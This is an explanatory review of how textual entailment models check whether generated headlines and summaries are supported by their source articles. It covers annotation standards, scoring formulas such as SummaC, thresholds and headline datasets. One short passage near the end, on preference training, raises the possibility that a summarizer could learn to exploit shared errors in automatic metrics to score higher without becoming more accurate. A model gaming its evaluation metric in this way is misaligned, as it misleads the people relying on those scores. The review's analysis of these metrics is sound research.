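# Checking generated headlines and summaries by textual entailment, and the effect of lexical overlap bias

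## What it means for an article to entail its headline

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to write a shorter version of a text. Headline generation is its most compressed form, reducing a whole article to one line. The output is fluent, but the article does not always support it. One way to catch these errors is to test for textual entailment, also called natural language inference (NLI). A model takes in the article and the headline and predicts whether the headline follows from the article.

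*Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the kind of error such a check has to catch. A summarization program condensed a story about the British royal family into the claim that "prince george is due to give birth to her second child" in mid-to-late April. The journalist had written that George might be days away from becoming an older brother, since the duchess was due to give birth around then. The program's summary is that sentence with the twelve words between "george" and "is due" removed, including the mention of the duchess. Its lexical overlap with the source, meaning the share of its words that also occur there, is therefore 100%, even though the claim is false.

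### What a reader would conclude

The working definition of entailment comes from a competition for language-understanding programs, run under a research network called PASCAL. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, wrote that a text T entails a hypothesis H when "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". Their first wording, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), defined entailment by whether people would infer the meaning of H from the meaning of T. The later wording emphasises what a reader would believe, and *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats it word for word.

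Formal semantics uses a stricter standard, under which T entails H only if H holds in every possible situation in which T holds. One pair from the competition shows the difference. The text is about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. A logician could object that he might have been badly wounded in the shootout and died of his wounds in 1994. Dagan and colleagues still counted the pair as entailment, because the context makes a death in 1993 very probable and they didn't require certainty. This looser standard seems right for headlines, since the strict one would reject many paraphrases that no editor would question.

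The drawback is that people differ over what a typical reader would conclude. The competition's annotators agreed on about 80% of the pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, then removed another 13% of the original pairs because they looked controversial, so the published test set makes entailment look more clear-cut than it is.

### Three labels, two of them failures

Later datasets call T the premise and still call H the hypothesis. In a headline check, the article is the premise and the headline is the hypothesis. These datasets also split the answer "no" into two labels. A pair is labeled contradiction if the hypothesis must be false given the premise, and neutral if the premise does not determine whether the hypothesis is true.

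Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected the 570,152 labelled pairs of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Crowdworkers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave the examples that there are animals outdoors (definitely true), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (might be true), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (definitely false). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the exercise to build MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs and takes its premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls,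 travel guides and the 9/11 Commission's report. None of the genres is daily newspaper reporting; the closest is probably a set of articles from the magazine *Slate*.

Entailment models for checking summaries mostly learn the relation from these two corpora, so the details of the instructions matter. The instructions used the word "definitely", which is stricter than "most likely", although here too workers could use what they knew about the world. Workers also assumed that the premise and hypothesis describe the same scene. Without that assumption, a report of a boat sinking in the Pacific would not contradict a report of a boat sinking in the Atlantic, because there could be two boats. The assumption suits headlines because a headline normally reports the same events as its article.

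When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of SNLI, all five labels matched for 58% of the pairs. Agreement corrected for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The five annotators used all three labels for one pair, whose premise was "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and whose hypothesis was that a happy woman in a fairy costume was holding an umbrella.

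A neutral verdict is harmless in most uses of NLI, but in a summary it is a failure, as Falke and colleagues point out in a footnote, because the source should entail everything in the summary. Readers take a headline as a report of the article, so they assume that anything extra in it is something the journalist found out. *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020) gives the example of a program that produced a headline saying home sales had risen "in november" from a lead sentence that named no month. The program probably got November from the phrase "this fall" in that sentence. The paper's annotators rejected another headline, "Three foreign boxers join British stable", over the single word "foreign", because the source had a promoter signing three world title contenders but nothing about where they were from.

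So a headline passes if it is labeled entailment and fails if it is labeled neutral or contradiction. This is awkward because the verdict depends on telling entailment from neutral, and neutral is the label people agree on least.

### Faithful, true, relevant

A summary is faithful if its source supports every claim in it. Matsumaru and colleagues call this truthfulness, and Falke and colleagues call it correctness. Both names can mislead, because a summary can be true even if its source doesn't support it.

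The standard example is a BBC article about the politician Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compares the article with a journalist's one-sentence summary and with sentences from several programs. The journalist correctly put the election in 2016, but the article never mentions the year, so by the definition this is an error of faithfulness. In a sample of 500 BBC articles, annotators found unsupported words in 77% of the journalists' sentences, which the researchers presumed to be true. A headline can also be faithful but false, if it repeats a mistake in the article.

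Not everybody accepts that a true addition should count as a fault. Maynez and colleagues would allow a summary to draw on background knowledge as long as the result is factual, and they noted that the field had no consensus on the point. But they also found that over 90% of the outside material that programs added at the time was wrong, so allowing true additions would have excused few of them.

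Relevance is a separate matter, and for a long time researchers measured nothing else. The usual measure is ROUGE, which scores a generated summary by how many words it shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order, with gaps allowed. If P is the shared words as a fraction of the generated summary and R is the shared words as a fraction of the reference, the score is usually 2PR/(P + R), times 100. This calculation doesn't use the article. For the Goldsmith story, one program wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" was the new mayor of London, which gets the party, the first name and the outcome wrong. That summary still scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, while one that said only that Zac Goldsmith had been chosen to contest the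 election scored 66.7.

A higher ROUGE score does not indicate fewer false claims. Falke and colleagues had crowdworkers check 100 summaries from each of three programs. The program with the lowest ROUGE-1 score, 39.5, had errors in 8% of its summaries, and the one with the highest, 41.5, had errors in 25%. Maynez and colleagues measured how well automatic scores rank summaries by faithfulness, where 1 is a perfect match to human judgment. ROUGE-1 reached 0.20 and the score from an entailment model reached 0.43, which is only moderate but more than twice as high. Entailment, however, does not measure whether a summary is interesting or relevant. An article always entails its own first sentence, so a program that copies that sentence every time gets a perfect score for faithfulness.

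Extractive summarizers copy text from the article, and abstractive ones reword it. The program that copied most had errors in 8% of its summaries, and Falke and colleagues suspect that rewording caused the higher error rates of the other two. But the program that copied most also produced the Prince George sentence. Copying whole sentences protects fairly well against false claims, but copying words and phrases does not, because joining them can create a false claim.

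Maynez and colleagues classify errors by where the material comes from. An intrinsic error wrongly combines material that is in the source. The Prince George sentence is an example, as is "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", from another program's summary of the Goldsmith article. The article mentions Khan, London and the office of mayor, but describes Khan as the likely Labour candidate. An extrinsic error adds material that the source lacks, like the name Nigel. Extrinsic errors were far more common in their sample, appearing in 63% to 72% of the summaries depending on the program, against 17% to 20% for intrinsic ones. The two types of error do not correspond to the NLI labels. Both the Prince George and Khan errors are intrinsic, but the first is a contradiction and the second is neutral, because nothing in the Goldsmith article rules out that Khan had once been mayor.

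### Hard cases

Headlines sometimes round numbers. One source had "69,700 local people to work" and its headline had "70,000 employees". The numbers are not strictly equal, but a typical reader of the source would accept the headline, and Matsumaru and colleagues' annotators did. By contrast, in *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* (2024), annotators with journalism degrees marked a headline as contradictory because it put Jeff Bezos's share sale at $1.9 billion instead of the article's $3.1 billion. The definition sets no cut-off for acceptable differences, and probably could not, because the tolerance depends on what the number is for. A difference of 300 people does not matter in a workforce of 70,000, but it matters a good deal in an election decided by 200 votes.

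A headline can be entailed even if it is not a complete sentence. "Strong sales for iTunes in Europe" has no verb, but Dagan and colleagues count it as entailed by a sentence about iTunes software selling strongly there. Under the guideline that Matsumaru and colleagues used, annotators judge any headline that is correct in headline style, whether or not it is a complete sentence. This is harder when the shortened form makes no claim. Their annotators marked "Football: Italian Serie A table" as not entailed by a lead about a match between Lazio and Roma. One could equally argue that a bare title is neither true nor false, so entailment does not apply.

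Background knowledge is harder, because the definition depends on it. Dagan and colleagues told annotators to assume what any news reader knows, such as that a company has a chief executive who is an employee, but not highly specific facts, such as the price Yahoo paid for the firm Overture. Many facts fall between these two kinds. For example, an article may mention "Barack Obama" in one place and the office of the president in another without connecting them, while the headline uses "President Obama". Maynez and colleagues count that as an intrinsic error, although the headline should pass if annotators can assume what any news reader knows.

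Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, gave these cases a class of their own. Write D for the document, E for knowledge of the outside world, s for the summary sentence and ⊨ for "entails". A sentence is faithful if D ⊨ s and contradicting if D ⊨ ¬s. If D entails neither s nor its negation, everything turns on E:

- the sentence is "Out-Dependent" if D and E together entail s;
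- it is "Fabricated" if even D and E together do not.

In one example of an Out-Dependent summary, the document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wears a green jacket, and the summary says that he wins the Masters Tournament. Readers who know that the winner receives a green jacket will see a paraphrase, while others will see an addition. Of 2,044 sentences by various language models, 12% were fabricated and 9% were Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, only 6% of sentences were unfaithful, while 16% were put in the unsure classes, which across all the models consist almost entirely of Out-Dependent sentences. For a model this accurate, more verdicts depend on the rule about background knowledge than on plain error. By contrast, in a 2020 study nearly everything the programs added was wrong, although the two studies used different texts and definitions.

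Published verdicts conflict most over opinions, rumours and conditions reported as fact. In one pair from the 2005 competition, the text attributed to the government the claim that two out of three Americans are fat. The hypothesis stated the claim as fact, and the official answer was True. The answer was also True for a pair in which the text dated the first settlements at Jakarta to "perhaps as early as" the 5th century and the hypothesis dropped the "perhaps". A text about Google filing for a stock market listing was judged to entail "Google goes public". Judges of summaries have been stricter. The journalism graduates marked "Apple to launch with iPad Air" as contradictory because the article was about a rumour. Falke and colleagues list as an error a summary in which a federal judge approves new police training materials in New York, when the original sentence began with "if".

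The "if" case is clear under any reading of the definition, because a person who learns what would follow from an approval does not conclude that the approval has happened. For reported claims, the answer depends on whether the reader trusts the speaker. Ding and colleagues let a summary state a claim as fact if the document attributes it to a clear source, but not if the source is anonymous. That rule would reconcile the government's figure with the Apple rumour. But they took it from the conventions of reading academic papers, and it suits news poorly. It would let a headline state a minister's accusation as fact, without mentioning the minister, because the minister is a clear source.

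Some sentences have two readings, only one of which the source supports. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) quotes a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source supports this if it means that Merkel spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, but not if it means that Trump commented on both subjects. Professional linguists found that 131 of 770 sentences from meeting summaries (17%) were ambiguous, whereas Ding and colleagues found less than 1% in their material. Much of the gap comes from what each team counts. Koupaee and colleagues include unstated inferences and claims out of context, and only 29% of their ambiguous sentences, about 5% of all the sentences, are ambiguous in meaning or grammar as the Merkel sentence is.

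The last case is a headline that passes but perhaps should not. An article reported that the cable company Comcast would charge its heaviest internet users more from the following year, and that the vast majority of customers would be unaffected. The headline was "Comcast to increase internet fees". The article entails the literal meaning of the headline, because the company is raising a fee for internet use. Yet most people who saw only the headline would expect a higher bill, and most of them would be wrong. *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* labels the pair neutral because the headline omits information that changes the scope of the story. That is a sensible editorial judgment, but it does not follow from the definition of entailment, which allows a hypothesis to omit any information as long as what remains is true.

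An entailment check does catch an omission when the article no longer supports the shortened claim. An article that calls Time Warner the world's largest media and internet company does not entail that Time Warner is the world's largest company. The Comcast headline also dropped a restriction, but the article still entails the headline, so a correct check would accept it. A publisher who wants headlines that do not mislead also needs to test what a reader would believe from the headline alone.

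### Which text is the premise

Whether a headline is entailed depends on the text chosen as the premise. In much research on headline generation, the program receives only the lead, the first sentence of the article, and the headline is then checked against that lead. A journalist writing a headline can draw on the whole article. When Matsumaru and colleagues had people judge 1,000 newswire headlines, the share judged to be entailed rose from 70% with the lead as premise to 93% with the full article. A headline that the lead doesn't entail may therefore contain invented information, or it may be supported later in the article.

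Under the reader's standard, lengthening the premise can also turn a pass into a fail, although in logic adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. If readers learned from a later paragraph that the cardinal lingered in hospital until January 1994, they would no longer infer that he died in 1993.

Including an article's publication date in the premise can change the entailment label. The Goldsmith article says the sitting mayor will step down "next year", so if the premise includes the 2015 dateline, the journalist's "2016" no longer adds information. The article about home sales appeared in August 2009, and its lead was about sales "last month". If the premise includes that date, the month must be July, and the headline's "in november" changes from neutral to contradiction.

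## How an entailment model scores a whole summary

Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences. Williams and colleagues counted an average of 22 words per premise in MNLI and 14 in SNLI. News articles are much longer. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, reported that the BBC articles in one standard test collection average 361 words and those from CNN and the *Daily Mail* 519. Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, conjectured that premise length is a key difference between NLI data and summary checking.

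If a program gives the model the whole article as one premise, it may have to cut off the end, along with any support for the summary there, because many models accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even when the article fits, the result can be badly wrong. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that was given an entire article and a three-sentence summary and put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. When the model compared one article sentence with one summary sentence at a time, the highest probability for that third sentence was 0.04.

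### From sentence pairs to one score

For any premise and hypothesis, the model computes a raw number for each label: e for entailment, n for neutral and c for contradiction. The softmax function turns these into three positive numbers that add up to 1. The entailment probability is exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(n) + exp(c)). Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, warn against treating this value as a true probability, because a model that outputs 0.9 is not necessarily right nine times out of ten.

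Falke and colleagues combined the sentence-level numbers with a formula that most later methods adapt. Write D for the article, d for one of its sentences, and s₁ to sₙ for the sentences of the summary S. Let N(d, s) be the probability that d entails s. The score of the summary is

σ(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ max N(d, sⱼ), with the maximum taken over all d in D.

For each summary sentence, the formula keeps the highest entailment probability from any article sentence, since support from one article sentence is enough. It then averages these probabilities across the summary, since every summary sentence needs support.

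Here is an invented example. The article has three sentences:

- d₁: The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street library.
- d₂: Its 40,000 books will go to the central branch.
- d₃: Residents had collected 3,000 signatures against the plan.

The summary has two: "The council will close the Mill Street library" (s₁) and "Residents welcomed the plan" (s₂). Suppose the model outputs these entailment probabilities:

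| | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| d₂ | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| d₃ | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Maximum | 0.96 | 0.08 |

The score is (0.96 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.52. If s₂ had said that residents opposed the plan, and d₃ had entailed it with probability 0.90, the score would have been 0.93. A headline normally counts as a single sentence, so n is 1 and the score is that sentence's maximum entailment probability.

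### Where the maximum fails

Taking the maximum assumes that a single article sentence provides all the support needed. The invented article supports the headline "Council to close library despite 3,000 signatures", but d₁ doesn't mention signatures and d₃ doesn't specify the plan. Each sentence supports only half of the headline, so a model that scores them separately should give both a low probability, and the check would then reject a faithful headline. Pronouns cause the same problem. The sentence about the 40,000 books supports "Mill Street library's books to move" only for a reader who knows what "its" refers to.

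Sentences in real summaries often combine material from more than one article sentence. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, estimated that 18% to 48% do so, depending on the dataset. In at least half of those cases, the article sentences did not all fall within five consecutive sentences. The estimate is rough because they matched sentences by shared words. Schuster and colleagues saw less of a problem in their own data, where most sentences made sense alone, but much of it was contracts and encyclopedia articles. A headline that compresses a whole story is more likely to need several article sentences to support it.

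A summary sentence can also contain more than one claim. Zhang and colleagues examined one which stated that Lufthansa had launched a fresh legal challenge against a pilots' strike that could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article supports the legal challenge but not the number of flights. On their rescaled measure, no article sentence scored above 0.61 for the whole summary sentence. After they split it in two, the part about the legal challenge reached 7.81 and the part about the flights only 1.74, so an editor can see which half to fix. Their method, InFusE, splits summary sentences this way. It also builds the premise by adding article sentences one by one, best first, until the neutral probability stops falling.

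Those are false rejections, but taking the maximum also produces false acceptances. It keeps only the most favourable judgment, so a single mistake by the model is enough to pass a false headline. Suppose the model wrongly predicts entailment for 1% of the article sentences it compares with a false headline, and that these mistakes are independent. The headline then has a 26% chance of passing when checked against a 30-sentence article.

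Taking the maximum also leaves out contradiction. If an article reports a claim in one paragraph and corrects it in another, a headline repeating the claim still gets a high score. To address this, Schuster and colleagues joined the sentences with the highest entailment probabilities and those with the highest contradiction probabilities into one premise, then ran the model again. On contracts averaging 80 sentences, their F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, rose from 0.42 to 0.53.

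### Reranking summaries by their scores

Falke and colleagues tested the formula by using it to choose between summaries. A summarization program usually keeps a list of likely outputs and prints the one it ranks highest. Reranking sorts this list by entailment score instead, in the hope that a faithful summary ranks first.

The researchers needed human judgments to test whether this worked. Crowdworkers saw each summary beside its article and marked each summary sentence as correct, incorrect or unclear. To save them time, the screen highlighted the article sentence that shared the most words with the summary sentence. A statistical model then combined the labels, giving more weight to reliable workers, and a summary counted as incorrect if any of its sentences was incorrect. In a trial on 140 sentences, agreement between the combined labels and those of two annotators from the researchers'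 lab levelled off at nine workers, at 0.74 after correction for chance.

For the validation experiment, the workers labelled five candidate summaries for each of 200 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. For 107 of the articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so the choice mattered. The program's first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles. The researchers then reranked the candidates with five entailment models. Four were neural networks from before large pretrained language models became widespread, and the fifth was BERT, a pretrained model that they had fine-tuned on MNLI.

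A second experiment did not use the summary-level formula. It used 373 sets, each containing an article sentence and two summary sentences with the same content, one correct and one incorrect. The experiment measured how often each model rated the incorrect sentence at least as high as the correct one.

| Ranked by | Accuracy on NLI data | Incorrect summary on top | Sentence pairs in the wrong order |
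|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer's own order | – | 42.1% | – |
| Chance | – | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Decomposable attention | 86.4% (SNLI) | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 73.7% (MNLI) | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | 88.5% (SNLI) | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 70.3% (MNLI) | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | 83.6% (MNLI) | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| People | – | – | 16.1% |

BERT replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one for 25 articles and did the opposite for 10, a net gain of 15. All 107 articles had a correct candidate, so every error was avoidable, yet more than half of the errors remained with BERT. ESIM improved the summaries of 23 articles and worsened those of 20, a net gain of only three.

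In the test on new data, ESIM ranked 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, with the summary improving for 11 articles and getting worse for 14. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the results are best read as showing no effect from ESIM on either set. The test was also harder, because a list of 100 candidates gives the model more chances to overrate an incorrect one. Falke and colleagues did not yet have the fine-tuned BERT model when they ran this test, so the experiment could not show whether that model's improvement would carry over to new articles.

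In the 373 comparisons, each premise was a single sentence, as in the training data, yet the best model put 32.4% of the pairs in the wrong order, twice the rate for people. Length was therefore not the only problem. Falke and colleagues suspected that news text was too different from the training data, and that the models relied on shortcuts such as lexical overlap. They found that even BERT relied on such shortcuts in a pair of sentences about Malcolm Fraser's former home.

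### SummaC

Two years later Laban and colleagues reported much better results. Their method arranges the entailment probabilities in a matrix like the one in the library example, with a row for each article sentence and a column for each summary sentence. In their own example, the matrix has four rows and three columns, and the column maximums are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average of these maximums is 0.67, but it would be 0.985 without the unsupported third summary sentence.

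This version is called zero-shot because only the entailment model needs training. Falke and colleagues had used the same formula, but the entailment model had changed. With decomposable attention, the weakest reranker in the earlier study, the zero-shot version scored 56.9% on the SummaC benchmark. It scored 72.1% with a larger pretrained model trained on MNLI and VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia edits, some of which reverse whether a passage supports a claim.

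Instead of taking the maximum, the convolutional version sorts the probabilities in each column into 50 bins, each 0.02 wide, and counts how many fall into each bin. With five bins, for example, a column containing 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 becomes the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. A convolutional layer, which here amounts to a weighted sum, turns the counts into a score for the summary sentence, and the method averages over sentences as before. The weights come from training on 10,000 artificial examples from FactCC, an earlier checker. Because the score no longer depends only on the highest probability, the method is less sensitive to a single mistake, but an editor can't trace the score back to one article sentence.

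The benchmark combines six sets of summaries with human verdicts on their faithfulness, including those from Falke and colleagues and from Maynez and colleagues. The share of faithful summaries varies from 7% to 91% across the sets, so a check that always gave the more common answer could score well on ordinary accuracy. Laban and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. A check that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure. The convolutional version averaged 74.4%. The best method without an entailment model was QuestEval, which averaged 69.4%. It generates questions and compares the answers from the summary and the article. SummaC was also faster, processing about 430 articles a minute compared with 23 for QuestEval. Most of the information was in the entailment probability, and the convolutional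 version scored 74.0% when it also used the neutral and contradiction probabilities.

Both versions scored below their averages on the data most like headlines, the one-sentence BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues. The zero-shot version scored 58.4% and the convolutional version 66.4%. A simple program that only checked whether the names in the summary appeared in the article beat the zero-shot version, with 63.3%.

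Laban and colleagues concluded that entailment models need sentence-sized input. Their figures support this for a model trained only on MNLI, whose balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% with whole texts to 70.3% with single sentences. A model also trained on VitaminC scored 72.1% either way, and 73.1% when it compared the whole article with one summary sentence at a time, so splitting the article did not help it in the zero-shot version. The right size of premise therefore depends on the training data as well as the length of the article.

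Zhong and Litman later divided long documents where a parser found a break in the argument, instead of after a fixed number of words. They measured AUC, the percentage chance that a random faithful summary scores higher than a random unfaithful one. With a sentence-level version of the checker MiniCheck, the new divisions raised AUC from 78.7 to 85.2 on scientific papers and from 83.2 to 87.5 on government reports. On summaries that each covered several news articles, AUC fell from 57.7 to 44.8, below the 50 expected from random guessing.

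### Average or minimum

A summary with even one unsupported sentence is unfaithful by definition, but averaging the sentence scores can hide that sentence. If nine sentences score 0.98 and the tenth scores 0.02, the average is 0.88, which looks like a passing score. The minimum would be 0.02. Yet when Laban and colleagues replaced the average with the minimum in the zero-shot version, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%.

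One explanation is that the minimum depends on a single judgment, so one mistaken low probability gives a faithful summary a low score. A better entailment model should then narrow the gap. Schuster and colleagues found some support for this. When they used a model trained on five datasets and joined the strongest sentences into one premise, the minimum did slightly better than the average, by 0.2 points over the same six datasets.

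The human verdicts may also be too lenient. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four collections, then compared the average and the minimum of each summary's judgments with the human verdict on the whole summary. The average correlated better with the human verdicts for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because they distort the minimum more than the average, but the researchers checked 492 sentences by hand and calculated that the error rates were too low to explain it. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found that 61 were unfaithful. A check that averages sentence scores may therefore agree with human labels partly because the annotators overlooked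 the same errors.

Zhong and Litman still average the sentence scores, but first raise each score to a power that grows with the complexity of the sentence's structure, because they found more errors in complicated sentences. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so a higher power makes them smaller. This raised AUC from 83.2 to 84.8 on government reports, but only from 79.6 to 79.7 on the one-sentence BBC summaries. A headline has only one sentence to score, so none of these refinements to the average helps much with headlines.

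### Choosing a threshold

A check accepts a summary if its score is above a threshold. A higher threshold lets through fewer false summaries but also rejects more of the faithful ones. No threshold is the obvious choice, because the probabilities are not calibrated and the maximum tends to rise with the length of the article. Schuster and colleagues found that the common default of 0.5 can be far from the best. On a dataset with document-length premises, tuning the threshold on 0.2% of the development data raised their model's F1 score from 0.35 to 0.41.

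Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of their six datasets, using labelled summaries from that dataset. A newsroom without labelled headlines can't do that, so it will probably get somewhat lower accuracy than the published figures. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but a publisher still has to choose one.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to missing unfaithful headlines and flagging faithful ones, but a publisher may care more about one of these errors. The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on how many headlines are unfaithful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines are unfaithful and the check correctly classifies 75% of each kind. It flags 75 unfaithful headlines and 225 faithful ones, so three out of four flagged headlines are fine. That may be tolerable if an editor reviews every flag, but deleting flagged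 headlines automatically would be wasteful.

### How researchers use the scores

The simplest use of the score is to compare summarization programs by their averages. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (Datta, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) still reports the convolutional SummaC score for summaries of Indian court judgments, which average about 4,500 words in the test set. These texts are very different from the news summaries on which Laban and colleagues tested the score.

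Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and added neighbouring sentences for context. They scored the summary sentence against each of these snippets, kept the highest score, and averaged the results over the summary. This adds a retrieval step to the 2019 formula. On European court judgments, adding two sentences on each side raised the zero-shot SummaC score only from 0.36 to 0.39, while the score from AlignScore, a newer checker, rose from 0.36 to 0.64. SummaC appears to make little use of the extra context. But they had no human verdicts for these summaries, so they could not tell whether AlignScore had become more accurate or just more lenient. They also had GPT-4o reword the summaries without changing the meaning, and the SummaC scores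 shifted moderately, particularly when the new version was shorter or used a negation.

A check used as a filter sends doubtful text back for correction. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that splits a news summary into claims and rewrites those whose contradiction score passes a threshold, changing as few words as possible. Two large language models, rather than an entailment classifier, score the claims. They consult Wikipedia and the open web as well as the article, so the system tests whether a claim is true more than whether the article supports it.

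*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) describes a reranking method that adds other scores to entailment. It selects individual sentences by combining the probability that the source supports a sentence with a score for how well the sentence covers the main content, which entailment does not measure. Another score detects candidates that repeat each other.

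Scores can also be used to train the summarizer. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, generated two similar summaries of each text and scored both with the convolutional SummaC and with a measure of sentence similarity. They kept a pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs, and trained the summarizer to favour that summary. In early trials they had used metric scores directly as rewards, but the summarizer often lost abilities it already had unless both it and the metric's model were large.

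Training on pairs ranked by SummaC alone was risky. It lowered the language model GPT-J's AlignScore result on BBC articles from 59.7 to 54.1, while training on pairs that both metrics agreed on raised it to 70.9. For BART, an older and smaller model, SummaC alone raised the result from 61.9 to 79.7, and agreement between the metrics raised it to 86.6. These large gains were measured by automatic checks, including ChatGPT's classification of the remaining errors, and not by human readers. If AlignScore and SummaC make some of the same mistakes, a model could learn to exploit them and score higher without becoming more accurate.

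## Entailment checks on headline data and generated headlines

Researchers used headlines as a source of entailment data long before they used entailment models to check headlines. In the 2000s they needed more example pairs than annotators could write, so they took pairs from newspapers, using an article's first sentence as the premise and its title as the hypothesis. They assumed that the sentence entailed the title. Burger and Ferro proposed this method in 2005 and found that the assumption held for only about half of their pairs.

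Faruqui and Padó (2011), in *Acquiring entailment pairs across languages and domains*, examined where an article's first sentence fails to entail its title. They dropped pairs that had no noun in common, contained a question, or had a sentence without a verb. This removed 44% of their English pairs, which came from the news agency Reuters. In samples of the remaining pairs, the first sentence entailed the title for 82.3% of the English Reuters pairs, 79.7% of the German Reuters pairs and 75.7% of the pairs from a Hindi news site. The figure was 70.7% for the *Stuttgarter Zeitung*, a regional daily, and only 21.6% for the weekly *Die Zeit*.

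The kind of publication mattered more than the language. News agencies usually put the main facts in the first sentence, but one Reuters article titled "Ford hopes Navigator will lure young buyers to Lincoln" began with an analyst's nickname for a car, the "Lincoln Town Truck". *Die Zeit* often used titles to entice readers, such as "Doris, it's green!" (in German) for a piece about a television channel that showed Doris learning to drive.

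Faruqui and Padó selected entailment pairs automatically, mainly by lexical overlap, with extra weight for words that are frequent in the article but rare elsewhere. In the English data, the odds that the first sentence entailed the title were about ten times as high when it contained all the title's words as when it contained none. They also checked for punctuation inside the title, which often signals two statements run together. At a setting that recovered 30% of the English entailment pairs, 94.3% of the selected pairs were correct, but for *Die Zeit* the best figure was 46.7%. This method also favours titles that copy the first sentence, so training data selected this way would contain few examples of entailment in different words.

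### Training on headlines that the lead does not support

Headline generators learn from the same kind of pair. The standard English training set has 3.8 million pairs from Gigaword, a newswire archive. Each pair contains an article's lead sentence (31 words on average) and the headline a journalist wrote for the whole article (478 words on average). If the headline contains information missing from the lead, the generator learns to add information. Matsumaru and colleagues suspected that this was one source of invented details like "in november".

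Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and a pair counted as entailment if at least two of them said yes. The same procedure was used for JAMUL, a collection of Japanese newspaper articles with their print headlines, with the first three sentences of each article as the premise.

| | Opening as premise | Full article as premise |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaword (first sentence) | 70.3% | 92.8% |
| JAMUL (first three sentences) | 61.4% | 94.2% |

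With 1,000 pairs per dataset, the margin of error is at most about three points, so sampling error does not explain the gap between the columns. When the judges could use the rest of the article, they found support for about three quarters of the Gigaword headlines that had failed and 85% of those in JAMUL, so most of the unsupported headlines were fine as journalism.

Matsumaru and colleagues removed the unsupported pairs, which meant building a classifier to find them. They decided against the obvious remedy, training on full articles, because it would require more computation and the longer inputs might make the headlines worse. The Japanese training corpus, JNC, also contains only the first three sentences of each article.

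For English, they took a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, that was already fine-tuned on MNLI, and trained it further on 761 of the pairs that people had judged. It misclassified 15 of 179 other pairs, an accuracy of 91.7%. Japanese had no large corpus like MNLI, so they collected labels from five crowdworkers for each of 12,000 pairs and fine-tuned a Japanese BERT model. This classifier reached 83.9% accuracy on 1,678 test pairs. Its accuracy on the full corpus was probably lower, because the researchers kept only the 56% of labeled pairs on which at least four of the five workers agreed, while the full corpus also included the kind of pairs that divided them.

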